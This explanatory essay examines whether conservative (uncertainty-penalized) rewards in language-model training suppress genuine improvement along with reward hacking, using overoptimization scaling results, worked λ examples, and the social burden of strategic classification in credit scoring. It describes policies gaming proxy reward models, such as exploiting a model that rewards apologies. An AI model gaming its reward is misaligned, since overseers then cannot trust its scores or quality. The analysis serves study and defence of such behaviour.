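# Do conservative rewards penalize genuine improvement along with gaming?

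## How a conservative reward can cost genuine quality

A conservative reward is a score that the designers of an AI system deliberately lower wherever it may be too high. AI systems learn from scores that only approximate what people want, and training tends to find the places where the approximation fails. Lowering doubtful scores reduces the reward for exploiting those failures, but it can also penalize an answer that looks doubtful only because it is better than anything in the data the score is based on. Research on people who adapt to automated decisions found a similar problem. When a bank raises its credit-score cutoff to shut out applicants who inflate their scores, it also makes loans harder to get for applicants who would repay them. Researchers call this difficulty the social burden.

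### Scores that stand in for quality

The true reward is the quality a designer wants, such as the accuracy of a summary or the soundness of medical advice. Experts cannot judge the millions of answers a language model produces in training, so designers substitute a proxy reward, a score that a computer can assign quickly. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the difference between an answer's true and proxy scores the proxy gap. Gaming, or reward hacking, raises the proxy reward without raising the true reward, while genuine improvement raises the true reward, whether or not the proxy reward also rises.

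For chatbots, the usual proxy is a reward model, a language model that outputs a number instead of text. People, or a larger model used in their place, pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. Training then adjusts the reward model until the difference between its scores for the two answers predicts the choice. Under the standard Bradley-Terry assumption, the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b is 1/(1 + e^(−(r_a − r_b))), where r_a and r_b are the scores. The trained reward model can then score any answer, including kinds of answer that no one compared.

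Designers use a reward model in two main ways. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers to a prompt and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The language model itself doesn't change. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm changes the language model (called the "policy") in many small steps so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Designers usually add a KL penalty for moving the policy's distribution of answers away from the starting model's. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the trained policy's answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become. The best policy under this penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score.

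*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a case of gaming in which a reward model had come to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy kept producing apologies, its scores stayed inflated, and the training run collapsed.

### A curve that rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) provide the standard measurement of how much a proxy reward can be optimized before the true reward stops improving. Human judgments were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" reward, as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized a language model against the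 proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed at first, flattened, and then fell. Going past the peak is overoptimization. Stopping so early, or restraining the policy so tightly, that attainable true reward goes unearned is underoptimization. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward followed two simple curves:

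- best-of-N sampling: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a describes the early gain, and b describes how quickly errors in the proxy reduce it. Both depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data used to train it. In the best-of-N formula, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b), and the gain is gone by d = a/b. The researchers chose this formula using results for N up to 1,000, then correctly predicted the results for N up to 60,000 before they had the data.

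Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. At a given divergence from the starting model, the gold reward was the same with the penalty as without it. The penalty only made the run settle sooner, much like early stopping. They warned that this could depend on their training settings. If it holds, a KL penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting point but doesn't separate gaming from improvement.

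A KL penalty strong enough to prevent overoptimization can also hold back genuine improvement. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a similar simulated judge and corrupted a quarter of the training labels. To prevent overoptimization by itself, the KL penalty had to be twenty times as large as when it was combined with a conservative score from several reward models, and the larger penalty considerably reduced gold reward. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a small model to summarize, then moved the anchor of the KL penalty from the starting model to a later version of the policy while keeping the same reward model. The share of summaries that the gold judge preferred to a reference summary rose from 59.6% to 67.5%. This was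 one run with one small model, but in that run the usual anchor had clearly limited quality.

The right amount of restraint depends on how much comparison data the designer has. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) treats the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The designer has M pairwise comparisons and lets the policy move a KL divergence of at most K. The average gain in true reward cannot exceed σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}), where p is the share of all possible answers that suits a given prompt. If K is much smaller than the logarithmic term, the policy misses improvement that the data could have supported, and if K is much larger, the data doesn't support the extra movement, which risks overoptimization. In the paper's experiments, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the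 peak gold reward grew roughly with √(log M), far more slowly than the number of comparisons.

### Why exploits and advances both look unfamiliar

Random error in the proxy would not by itself produce the fall in true reward. Gao and colleagues showed this for the case where the proxy equals a normally distributed true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. In that case, each unit gained in proxy score raises the expected true reward by Var(true)/(Var(true) + Var(noise)), so the expected true reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. They attributed the downturn mainly to the reward model's failures on answers unlike those in its training data (out-of-distribution answers). For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model would give higher scores to longer answers even when the extra words no longer helped.

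The reward model learns from answers written by the starting model, but reinforcement learning changes the policy, so the reward model must then score answers unlike those it learned from. Ackermann and colleagues point out that adding more comparisons of the starting model's answers may not fix this. If a reward model is too simple to match human preferences everywhere, the best fit to the starting model's answers is in general not the best fit to the new ones, even with unlimited data. Best-of-N sampling can also produce unfamiliar answers, without any training, because a batch of several hundred answers contains oddities that a batch of four seldom does. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) applied best-of-N sampling to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and had dropped to 71.5% by N = 512.

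Excellent answers are unfamiliar because the starting model rarely writes them, so few appear in the comparisons. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on rewards based on a rubric, a checklist that a language model fills in for each answer. The rubric agreed with a stronger model's preference on 66.2% of pairs of answers from a weak model, but on 40.3% of pairs from a better model. The researchers counted ties as errors, and the checklist often gave two good answers the same mark, so 40.3% does not mean the rubric did worse than chance.

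Errors of this sort do the most damage because optimization multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/β), which puts most of the weight on the top-scoring answers. Zhang and colleagues calculated that when a proxy reverses the order of the best answers, results look acceptable while the policy stays near its starting point, then collapse as it moves away. A proxy that ranked only the best tenth of answers correctly and misgraded most of the rest came close to the optimum at moderate divergence. So a reward model's accuracy matters most on the best answers, where it has the least data, and a penalty on unfamiliar answers affects those answers most.

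Rarity is a poor guide to error. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* notes that correct but alternative lines of reasoning can be rare among a model's attempts at a problem. The 2026 paper therefore treats rarity and uncertainty separately, and gives a bonus to answers that are rare and have low uncertainty. Whatever the scoring rule, selection can find a good answer only if the starting model already gives it some probability, a property called coverage.

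### Subtracting for uncertainty

The simplest conservative reward takes the proxy score r and subtracts a multiple of some measure of uncertainty u:

conservative reward = r − λu

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and when λ = 0 the reward is just the plain proxy. The uncertainty u might be the disagreement among several reward models. Yu and colleagues instead train a small network on ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal features. They use its prediction error as u, which tends to be larger on unusual answers.

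Take three candidate answers to one prompt. The first, o, is ordinary. The second, g, is better than o and unfamiliar. The third, h, is an exploit with a higher proxy score than g. Assume that uncertainty rises from o to g to h. For g to beat the exploit, r_g − λu_g must exceed r_h − λu_h. For g to beat the ordinary answer, r_g − λu_g must exceed r_o − λu_o. Solving both for λ gives

(r_h − r_g)/(u_h − u_g) < λ < (r_g − r_o)/(u_g − u_o)

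If the penalty is below this range, the exploit scores highest, or at least higher than g. A penalty above the range lowers g's score below that of the ordinary answer, so the improvement is lost.

Suppose o has r = 1.0 and u = 0, g has r = 1.8 and u = 0.5, and the exploit h has r = 2.2 and u = 0.9. The lower limit is 0.4/0.4 = 1 and the upper limit is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, so any λ between 1 and 1.6 selects g. If the exploit's uncertainty is instead 0.6, the lower limit rises to 0.4/0.1 = 4, which is above the upper limit, so no λ selects g.

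| λ | Score of o | Score of g | Score of h if u = 0.9 | Winner | Score of h if u = 0.6 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.80 | 2.20 | h | 2.20 | h |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.55 | 1.75 | h | 1.90 | h |
| 1.2 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.12 | g | 1.48 | h |
| 1.8 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.58 | o | 1.12 | h |
| 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.55 | −0.05 | o | 0.70 | o |

With u = 0.6, the exploit wins for every λ below 2 and the ordinary answer wins for every λ above it. A designer who raised λ step by step would see the gaming stop at 2 and might call the penalty a success, even though the best answer never won. With these scores, no λ selects g unless the exploit's uncertainty is above 0.75. The exploit must be more uncertain than the improvement by a margin that grows with its advantage in score.

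If the exploit's uncertainty is 0, its score stays at 2.2 whatever λ is, and it always wins. This can happen when several reward models make the same mistake and so agree about a bad answer. Changing the shape of the penalty does not help, because any rule that ranks answers higher as r rises and lower as u rises will rank an exploit with a higher score and lower uncertainty above g. This includes the reciprocal discount that *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses instead of subtraction to avoid punishing early exploration too heavily.

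The same inequalities apply to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where they determine whether training multiplies the probability of g by more than that of h or o. One λ has to serve every prompt, and the range that works for one prompt may not overlap the range that works for another. Theory can suggest a value for λ but doesn't settle the choice. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) considers an adversary who can shift the reward toward low values but incurs a penalty for doing so. For normally distributed uncertainty, the paper derives λ = 1/(2β), where u is the variance of the reward and β is the weight of the KL penalty. In the example above, that λ would select g only if β were between about 0.31 and 0.5. The paper also states that the variance term is useful only if it tracks the reward model's actual epistemic uncertainty.

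### What a higher average can hide

A conservative reward may raise average quality while losing every good unfamiliar answer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that exploits are worth 0, ordinary answers 1 and excellent ones 2. Over 100 prompts, the plain proxy selects 60 exploits and 40 excellent answers, for an average of 0.8. With a severe penalty added, it selects the ordinary answer every time, and the average rises to 1.0.

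On GSM8K, selecting answers for familiarity alone worked almost as well as combining familiarity with the reward model's score. At N = 512, Yu and colleagues got 71.5% accuracy with the reward model alone and 81.1% when they added the uncertainty penalty. When they dropped the reward model's score and picked the answer with the lowest uncertainty, they still got 80.3%. Most of the gain was therefore possible without looking for good unusual answers. We can't tell from the accuracy figures whether the combined score still selected any of those answers.

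To judge a conservative reward, in lending or in language models, we therefore need to know how much gaming it stopped, how much genuine quality it lost, what the baseline was, and what information separated the exploits from the improvements.

Whether a conservative reward seems worthwhile can depend on the baseline. On GSM8K, the combined score is 9.6 points ahead of the plain reward model at N = 512, but only 1.8 points ahead of the same model at its best N. A designer who could find that best N would get most of the benefit without the combined score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a procedure, HedgeTune, for tuning the sampler to stop before the true reward falls.

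Lost quality is harder to measure, because it requires knowing which marked-down answers were good. In mathematics, an answer key can show this. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked a reward against a key on all 25,600 answers that the policy produced in each training run. The reward was slightly conservative overall, and its average never exceeded the policy's actual accuracy. The judge used for comparison undervalued correct answers about twice as much as this reward did.

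## Raising a credit-score threshold against gaming

Lenders in the United States use credit scores to decide who gets a loan. Even borrowers who would repay do things purely to raise their scores, such as opening a certain number of credit lines within a certain time. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019) proved that, for a broad class of costs, a lender that gains accuracy by raising its cutoff against such gaming also increases the social burden.

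### The lender and the applicants

The lender publishes a classifier f, a rule that accepts (f(x) = 1) or rejects (f(x) = 0) each possible set of features x, such as debts, income and number of accounts. Each applicant has a label y, which is 1 if she would repay and 0 if she would default. She sees the rule and can change her features from x to x′ at a cost c(x, x′), but this doesn't change her label. Acceptance is worth 1 to her, so her best response is the x′ that maximizes f(x′) − c(x, x′). If the rule already accepts her, or if acceptance would cost more than 1, she changes nothing.

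Milli and colleagues measure two things. Institutional utility is the lender's accuracy after everyone has responded, meaning the probability that its decision matches the label. The social burden is the average cost of the cheapest route to acceptance for people who would repay:

burden(f) = E[ min c(x, x′) over all x′ that f accepts | y = 1 ]

They also assume that costs are "outcome monotonic". Let ℓ be the probability that someone with given features repays. Moving to features with the same or a lower ℓ is free. Moving to features with a higher ℓ costs more the higher the new ℓ is and the lower the starting ℓ was. The idea is that paying back loans is harder than going bankrupt.

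Under this assumption, every rule has the same effect as a threshold on ℓ. For any rule, let τ be the lowest ℓ among the features it accepts. An applicant below τ who wants a loan will move to a point with likelihood exactly τ, since going higher costs more. An applicant above τ whose original features the rule rejects can move down to an accepted point at no cost. The rule therefore accepts everyone who can reach τ at a cost of at most 1. A rule that accepts everyone with ℓ ≥ τ lets in the same people at the same cost, so it has the same accuracy and burden.

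If nobody gamed, the best threshold would be 0.5, because the lender would accept exactly the applicants who are more likely to repay than to default. When people game, some applicants below 0.5 move up to the threshold, and the lender accepts people who will probably default. Raising the threshold shuts out the least creditworthy of them first, so accuracy improves. Accuracy peaks when reaching the threshold is only just worthwhile for an applicant with ℓ = 0.5. This threshold is called the Stackelberg optimum, after an economic model in which a leader commits to a move and others respond. Any higher threshold turns away people who would probably repay.

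Raising the threshold never lowers the burden, because a higher threshold costs at least as much to reach. If two thresholds differ in accuracy, the higher one also carries a strictly higher burden. Some people get in under the lower threshold but not the higher one, and the higher one costs them more to reach. The model gives everyone some chance of repaying, so some of these people would have repaid. Any threshold that is more accurate than a threshold of 0.5 therefore carries a higher burden.

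### A worked example

Suppose ℓ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and reaching a threshold τ from ℓ costs 4(τ − ℓ). Moving up by as much as 0.25 is then worthwhile, so the lender accepts everyone with ℓ of at least a = τ − 0.25. Its accuracy is ½ + a − a². People who would repay have density 2ℓ, so the burden is the integral of 4(τ − ℓ)·2ℓ from 0 to τ, which is 4τ³/3.

| Threshold | Who gets in | Accuracy | Social burden | Share of defaulters accepted | Share of repayers refused |
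|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ℓ ≥ 0.25 | 68.75% | 0.167 | 56.25% | 6.25% |
| 0.6 | ℓ ≥ 0.35 | 72.75% | 0.288 | 42.25% | 12.25% |
| 0.75 | ℓ ≥ 0.5 | 75% | 0.5625 | 25% | 25% |

The lender would also get 75% accuracy with a threshold of 0.5 and no gaming, so the strictest threshold restores all the accuracy lost to gaming. Everyone with ℓ of at least 0.5 still gets a loan, but those below 0.75 must now pay to qualify, and someone at exactly 0.5 pays the full value of the loan.

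Raising the threshold doesn't reduce the amount of gaming. At each of the three thresholds, a quarter of all applicants change their features, and their total effort is the same. The applicants who game the score are all more likely to default than to repay when the threshold is 0.5, but all more likely to repay when it is 0.75. The higher threshold therefore protects the lender by shifting the gaming from bad applicants to good ones.

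The size of the burden depends on how one measures it. At a threshold of 0.75, a person with ℓ = 0.1 who would repay counts as 2.6 in the social burden calculation, although she would never spend more than 1. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, count only the effort that qualified people actually spend. In the example, that effort is 0.083, 0.108 and 0.146 per repaying borrower at the three thresholds, a rise of about three quarters, while the social burden more than triples. Milli and colleagues prefer their own measure because it doesn't assume that people respond optimally. They add that the conflict with accuracy remains if one uses the expected utility of repaying applicants instead.

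### What the FICO data show

Milli and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 credit scores from 2003, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. The scores come from the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007). A default means falling at least 90 days behind on at least one account during the following 18 to 24 months. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) note in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that this covers any account the credit bureau knew of, and that the risk of default on a single new loan is much lower.

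The data support two of the model's conditions. The probability of repayment rises with the score, so a threshold on the score works like a threshold on ℓ. Black borrowers who repay also tend to have lower scores than white borrowers who repay. The study calls the difference in burden between these two groups the social gap. The gap is positive at every threshold and grows as the threshold rises.

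Milli and colleagues assumed that raising a score costs everyone the same amount, α per point, and tried several values of α. The gap at a threshold τ then equals α times the area, below τ, between the two groups' cumulative score distributions. The data determine the direction of the gap and how it changes with the threshold, but its size scales with the assumed α. The study did not observe anyone changing a score, and could not have, because the public data contain only score distributions and default rates by group, as *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) describes. The groups also differ greatly in size. *Fair Sequential Selection Using Supervised Learning Models* (2021) reports 133,165 white and 18,274 Black borrowers.

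Milli and colleagues then let the cost per point differ by group, since a persistent wage gap makes it harder for Black borrowers to pay down debt. If two groups had identical scores but one paid κ times as much to change them, the gap between their burdens would be κ − 1 times the other group's burden. With κ = 2 in the worked example, this gap would grow from 0.167 at a threshold of 0.5 to 0.5625 at 0.75.

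Unequal costs also affect who gets a loan. With doubled costs, moving up is worthwhile only within 0.125 of the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, the lender would refuse applicants from the disadvantaged group with ℓ between 0.5 and 0.625, although it accepts equally creditworthy applicants from the other group. Lowering the threshold to 0.625 would admit them, along with members of the other group whose ℓ is as low as 0.375. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) proves a general version of this for a lender that must apply one rule to both groups. The lender's best rule excludes some qualified members of the disadvantaged group and admits some unqualified members of the other. Subsidizing the disadvantaged group's costs can lead the lender to choose a new rule that leaves both groups worse off and benefits only the lender.

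### Less costly defences

A lender can choose a threshold between the two extremes. In the example, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 gains 4 points of accuracy and adds 0.121 to the burden, while raising it further to 0.75 gains only 2.25 more points and adds another 0.275 to the burden. Milli and colleagues argue that the right compromise depends on the setting. An aid organization choosing whom to help after a disaster can't expect people in need to do much to prove it, but it also has to avoid losing scarce supplies to people who game the rule.

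They also point to Nash equilibria, in which the lender has no reason to change its threshold given how applicants have responded. Everyone who games ends up exactly at the threshold, where the lender can't tell them apart, so it has no reason to reject them as long as at least half would repay. In the example, the average ℓ of those who game is τ − 0.125, so every threshold from 0.625 to 0.75 is an equilibrium. The lowest has an accuracy of 73.4% and a burden of 0.326. But Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, showed that stable thresholds disappear if any fixed share of applicants, chosen at random, never games. A lender that kept refitting its threshold to the latest data would alternately raise and lower it.

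Jagadeesan and colleagues also question whether people game as well as the model assumes. They considered all models in which nobody spends more on gaming than acceptance is worth and nobody loses acceptance when the threshold falls. Under mild further assumptions, assuming that everyone responds optimally leads to the highest optimal threshold and the highest burden within this class. If half the applicants in the example never gamed, the most accurate threshold would be 0.625 instead of 0.75. If nobody gamed, a threshold of 0.75 would be 68.75% accurate, the same as ignoring gaming when everyone does it.

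If people gamed a cutoff perfectly, the data should show a cluster of people at the cutoff and nobody just below it. Lenders commonly used a score of 620 as the cutoff for prime-rate loans, but Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that the 2003 scores show no such cluster. This isn't conclusive, because lenders may have used other cutoffs and other information. Jagadeesan and colleagues also cite a field experiment in Kenya that paid participants if an app classified them as high earners. Participants who saw the app's formula tended to change their behaviour in the direction the formula rewarded, but their responses varied widely. Scores on New York's high school exit exams did cluster at the pass marks, because teachers who knew the marks adjusted scores to just above them. The clusters disappeared after the state reformed grading in 2012.

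Randomness can protect the lender without requiring extra effort from qualified applicants. Suppose that in the worked example the chance of acceptance rises steadily from 0 at ℓ = 0.375 to 1 at ℓ = 0.625. Each step up then takes at least as much effort as it adds to the chance of acceptance, so nobody gains by gaming. Accuracy is 74.5%, and the lender refuses 25.5% of the people who would repay, almost the same as with a threshold of 0.75. Braverman and Garg proved that for a broad class of cost functions, some rule of this kind always maximizes accuracy minus qualified people's effort.

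Their approach helps most when gaming costs little. If reaching the threshold cost less than 2(τ − ℓ) in the example, the lender would need a threshold above 1 to restore its accuracy, and no such threshold exists. Braverman and Garg give a case with only two possible feature values. Half the population is qualified, and an unqualified person can pass for a qualified one at a cost of 0.5. Every fixed rule is right 50% of the time, but a rule that always accepts the better value and accepts the worse one half the time is right 75% of the time.

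Lenders may find such a rule hard to adopt. The law may require identical decisions for identical applicants. The lender also has a reason to break its promise, because once nobody has gamed, a sharp cutoff at 0.5 would be more accurate. Braverman and Garg therefore suggest adding noise to the features the lender sees. The lender can't remove this noise afterwards, and in the two-value case the noise raises a fixed rule's accuracy to 75% as well. They also examine two groups with the same qualifications but different gaming costs. In their example, the most accurate single threshold serves the smaller group worse whether its costs are higher or lower than the other group's. Enough noise makes the lender's accuracy equal for both groups, and for some costs it also raises overall accuracy.

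Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, extended the argument to rules with any number of features. The best randomized rule can never be less accurate than the best fixed one, since the lender can put all the probability on that fixed rule. They show that the best randomized rule is strictly more accurate if the best fixed rules still make errors and two of them require incompatible responses from applicants. This might happen when two sets of features carry similar information and gaming both is harder than gaming one.

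Randomizing a threshold for fairness can still reduce accuracy. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, studied pairs of similar applicants of whom only one would find it worthwhile to reach a fixed threshold. They drew thresholds at random and measured the largest difference in expected outcome per unit of difference between two people. On 5,000 data points generated from the FICO distributions, this measure fell from 4.421 to 0.100, while the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell from 0.986 to 0.975. In data on law students and the bar exam, even the mildest version lowered the F1 score from 0.680 to 0.587. Both tests simulated the applicants' responses from an assumed cost.

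### From loan applicants to AI-generated answers

The comparison with AI training depends on whether the applicant corresponds to a single answer or to the policy. If it is an answer, the lending model's fixed label fits, because an answer's quality doesn't change. A good answer that a conservative reward marks down is then like a creditworthy borrower whom the lender refuses. But the policy is what adapts to the reward, and the quality of its answers can rise or fall as it does. Nobody in the lending model becomes more creditworthy, so the theorem shows a burden on people who already qualified, not a penalty on improvement. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that the burden might be acceptable if a rule led people to improve, but studying that case requires a model in which effort can change the label.

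A higher threshold also works differently from a conservative reward. Subtracting the same amount from every answer's score has no effect in the two main uses of a reward model. In best-of-N sampling, the same answer still scores highest. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, subtracting k multiplies every answer's weight by e^(−k/β), and this factor cancels when the weights are turned into probabilities. A higher threshold matters only where answers must reach a fixed score to earn any reward.

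An uncertainty penalty, as in r − λu, has an effect because u differs between answers. Once applicants have gamed their scores up to the threshold, the lender sees the same score for good and bad ones, whereas the reward designer has a second measurement, u, that may distinguish an exploit from an improvement. The penalty can also create the problem that Hu and colleagues describe, since a good unfamiliar answer needs a higher raw score than an equally good familiar one, just as a borrower with higher costs needs a higher ℓ to get the same loan.

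How strict the defence should be depends on how well the people or algorithm being scored can game the rule. Jagadeesan and colleagues argue for leniency on the assumption that people misjudge the rule or can't fully control their features. A training algorithm is closer to the New York teachers, since it receives the score of each answer it tries and can adjust the policy over many steps. Designers have some control over how easily the algorithm can game the reward, because they choose the KL penalty and the number of samples, while a lender usually can't decide how hard it is to raise a credit score.

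The harm also falls on different people. Borrowers have to put in more effort, while in AI training, users get worse answers than the model could have given. The closest match in the worked example is therefore the share of would-be repayers who are refused, which rises from 6.25% to 25%, rather than the social burden. The lender's accuracy already includes these refusals, just as average true reward already includes forgone quality. A designer who could measure true reward would thus have a reason to avoid an excessive penalty, even without considering anyone else's interests. In practice, designers have trouble measuring what they lost, as do lenders, who don't learn whether the people they refused would have repaid.

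## Scoring rules for people who can either cheat or improve

In the lending model, a stricter cutoff can only sort people, because their labels never change. Many scoring rules also change the people they score. Suppose a school sets an exam and some of the answers have leaked. A student can raise her mark by studying, which teaches her the material, or by memorizing the leaked answers, which doesn't. The school sees only the mark. A scoring rule that students couldn't influence would end cheating, but it would also remove the reason to study. The school needs a rule that makes studying the better choice.

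### Which kinds of effort a rule can induce

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, give a student a fixed number of hours to divide among several activities. The evaluator can't see the hours, only features such as marks. Feature i has the value

F_i = f_i(Σ_j α_ji x_j)

where x_j is the time spent on activity j, α_ji is how much an hour of that activity contributes to the feature, and f_i is an increasing function that allows for diminishing returns. The evaluator announces a rule that turns the features into a score, and the student divides her time to maximize it. Kleinberg and Raghavan consider only monotone rules, under which a student with higher marks in everything never gets a worse score.

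Suppose an hour of memorizing leaked answers adds 3 points to the exam mark and an hour of study adds 2. If the exam mark is the only feature, no monotone rule can make study the best choice, because 40 minutes of memorizing raises the mark as much as an hour of study.

The grade could also include homework. An hour of study adds 2 points to each mark, while an hour of copying homework adds 3 points to the homework mark alone. If the exam has weight w, homework has weight 1 − w, and returns don't diminish, an hour of study adds 2 points to the grade, memorizing adds 3w, and copying adds 3(1 − w). Study is the best use of time for any w between 1/3 and 2/3, even though cheating raises either individual mark faster.

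This stops working if cheating is fast enough. If each kind of cheating adds 5 points an hour, a student can replace an hour of study with 24 minutes of memorizing and 24 minutes of copying. Both marks stay the same, and she has 12 minutes left to raise them further. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that some linear rule makes the desired activity optimal unless a mix of other activities produces the same features in less time. In that case no monotone rule does, even a nonlinear one. The same holds for combinations of activities, and an efficient algorithm finds the weights when they exist.

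Multiplying all the weights by the same number changes nothing in this model. Study becomes worthwhile because of a second mark that study raises and memorizing doesn't. The designer has to know how much each activity adds to each feature, and the result assumes that students know the rule and respond to it perfectly. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes the latter assumption for pass/fail decisions by allowing for people who may not fully understand the rule or how their features affect one another. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) also covers pass/fail decisions. In its linear model, one linear classifier judges everyone correctly after they have responded, and everyone who is able to improve qualifies.

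### Why the designer needs causal knowledge

Suppose the school finds that students who complete many practice problems know the material better. Practice may produce knowledge, or students who already know the material may like to practise more. Giving credit for completed problems would raise knowledge in the first case, but in the second, students would fill in worksheets and learn nothing. The school's records could look the same either way.

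Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the improvement that a rule produces as the average label after people respond to it minus the average label before. They proved that anyone who can reliably design rules with positive improvement can also discover cause and effect. Imagine a procedure that takes data and how hard each variable is to change, and either returns a rule that produces improvement or reports that none exists. It could be used to find out which of two directly linked variables, A and B, causes the other. With B as the label and people who can change only A, the procedure returns a rule if A causes B and reports that none exists if B causes A. Past records can't settle such questions in general, so the procedure must rely on causal knowledge from another source, such as experiments. The proof assumes that changing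 a cause can always raise its effect on average.

Rewarding causes and ignoring everything else isn't enough. In one of their examples, studying (X) raises knowledge (Y), which raises the mark (Z). The rule rewards only the mark, which has no effect on knowledge. If changing X and Z together takes less effort than changing them separately, students who try to raise their marks also study more, and knowledge rises. If the two compete for the same hours, the same rule makes students study less. In this example, multiplying the reward per point by k multiplies both responses by k, so higher stakes increase the gain in knowledge under a good rule and the loss under a bad one.

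The lending theorem also depends on knowing which features are causes. Its costs are outcome-monotonic, and Miller and colleagues showed that constructing such costs requires that knowledge.

### When a higher pass mark leads to more study

In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025), cheating and improvement each have a cost and an uncertain gain in score. Improvement costs more, tends to raise the score more, and makes the person qualified. Each person compares how much each option would increase her chance of passing with its cost.

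Suppose that passing the exam is worth 1, with effort measured in the same units. Memorizing takes 0.1 of effort and adds between 0 and 10 points, with every amount equally likely. Studying takes 0.3 and adds between 0 and 20 points. A student who is g points short passes with probability 1 − g/10 if she memorizes (for g up to 10) and 1 − g/20 if she studies. Memorizing is better when she is less than 4 points short, studying is better from 4 to 14 points, and neither is worth the effort beyond 14.

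| Score without extra effort | Response to a pass mark of 60 | Response to a pass mark of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 46 | Gives up | Gives up |
| 46 to 56 | Studies | Gives up |
| 56 to 60 | Memorizes | Studies |
| 60 to 66 | Passes already | Studies |
| 66 to 70 | Passes already | Memorizes |

Raising the pass mark gets students with scores from 56 to 66 to study, while those with scores from 46 to 56 stop studying. The number who study rises only if the upper range contains more students than the lower one. Some students in the upper range may already know the material, and their extra study doesn't increase the number who are qualified.

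If studying costs 0.6 instead of 0.3, nobody studies at either pass mark. Students up to 9 points short memorize, and the rest give up. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh proved in general that whether anyone improves depends on the relative cost and effectiveness of cheating and improving, while the threshold determines only which people improve.

They also compared a firm that anticipates these responses with one that doesn't. Under fairly restrictive conditions, including symmetric score distributions, the firm that anticipates them sets a higher threshold. As in the lending model, this shifts cheating from unqualified people to qualified ones. If improving is easy enough, both groups also improve more. But when a firm lowers the threshold for a disadvantaged group to equalize outcomes, members of that group may have less reason to improve. To find the right threshold, the firm needs to know how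 hard it is to cheat and to improve, and how much each raises the score.

### Strictness when effort is real

A school can safely be strict if nobody can cheat. Suppose that students who score 60 know enough to pass, and that every student can genuinely gain up to 10 points by studying. Attias, Blum and colleagues (2025) point out in *PAC Learning with Improvements* that any pass mark from 60 to 70 then produces no errors. Everyone who passes knows enough, and everyone who already knew enough can pass, by studying more if necessary. If the 10 points came from leaked answers instead, only a pass mark of exactly 70 would work, since a mark of 65 would pass students whose honest score is 55. So when improvement is real, a school that is unsure of the right standard can err on the high side, as long as students who already know enough can still reach the pass mark. But Attias and colleagues don't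 count the extra work these students must do as an error, so their measure leaves out the social burden.

Their measure also assumes that people who can reach a wrongly accepted set of features will move there. In one example, everyone between 0.25 and 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1 is qualified, except at a single point that no finite sample will reveal. People outside this range can move anywhere, and people inside it can't move. A rule that accepts the bad point may attract everyone from outside, while a rule that avoids this risk by accepting very little rejects many qualified people. No learning method can guarantee an expected error below 25% here. Sharma and Sun (2025), in *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents*, extend the model to repeated decisions, in which more and more people may exploit one false positive, and find that cautious rules also do well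 there.

In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026), a single action can be partly gaming and partly improvement. A person who changes her features becomes as likely to be qualified as people who already had those features. With one feature, the most accurate threshold then lies between the threshold that ignores people's responses and the threshold that treats every response as gaming, or equals one of them.

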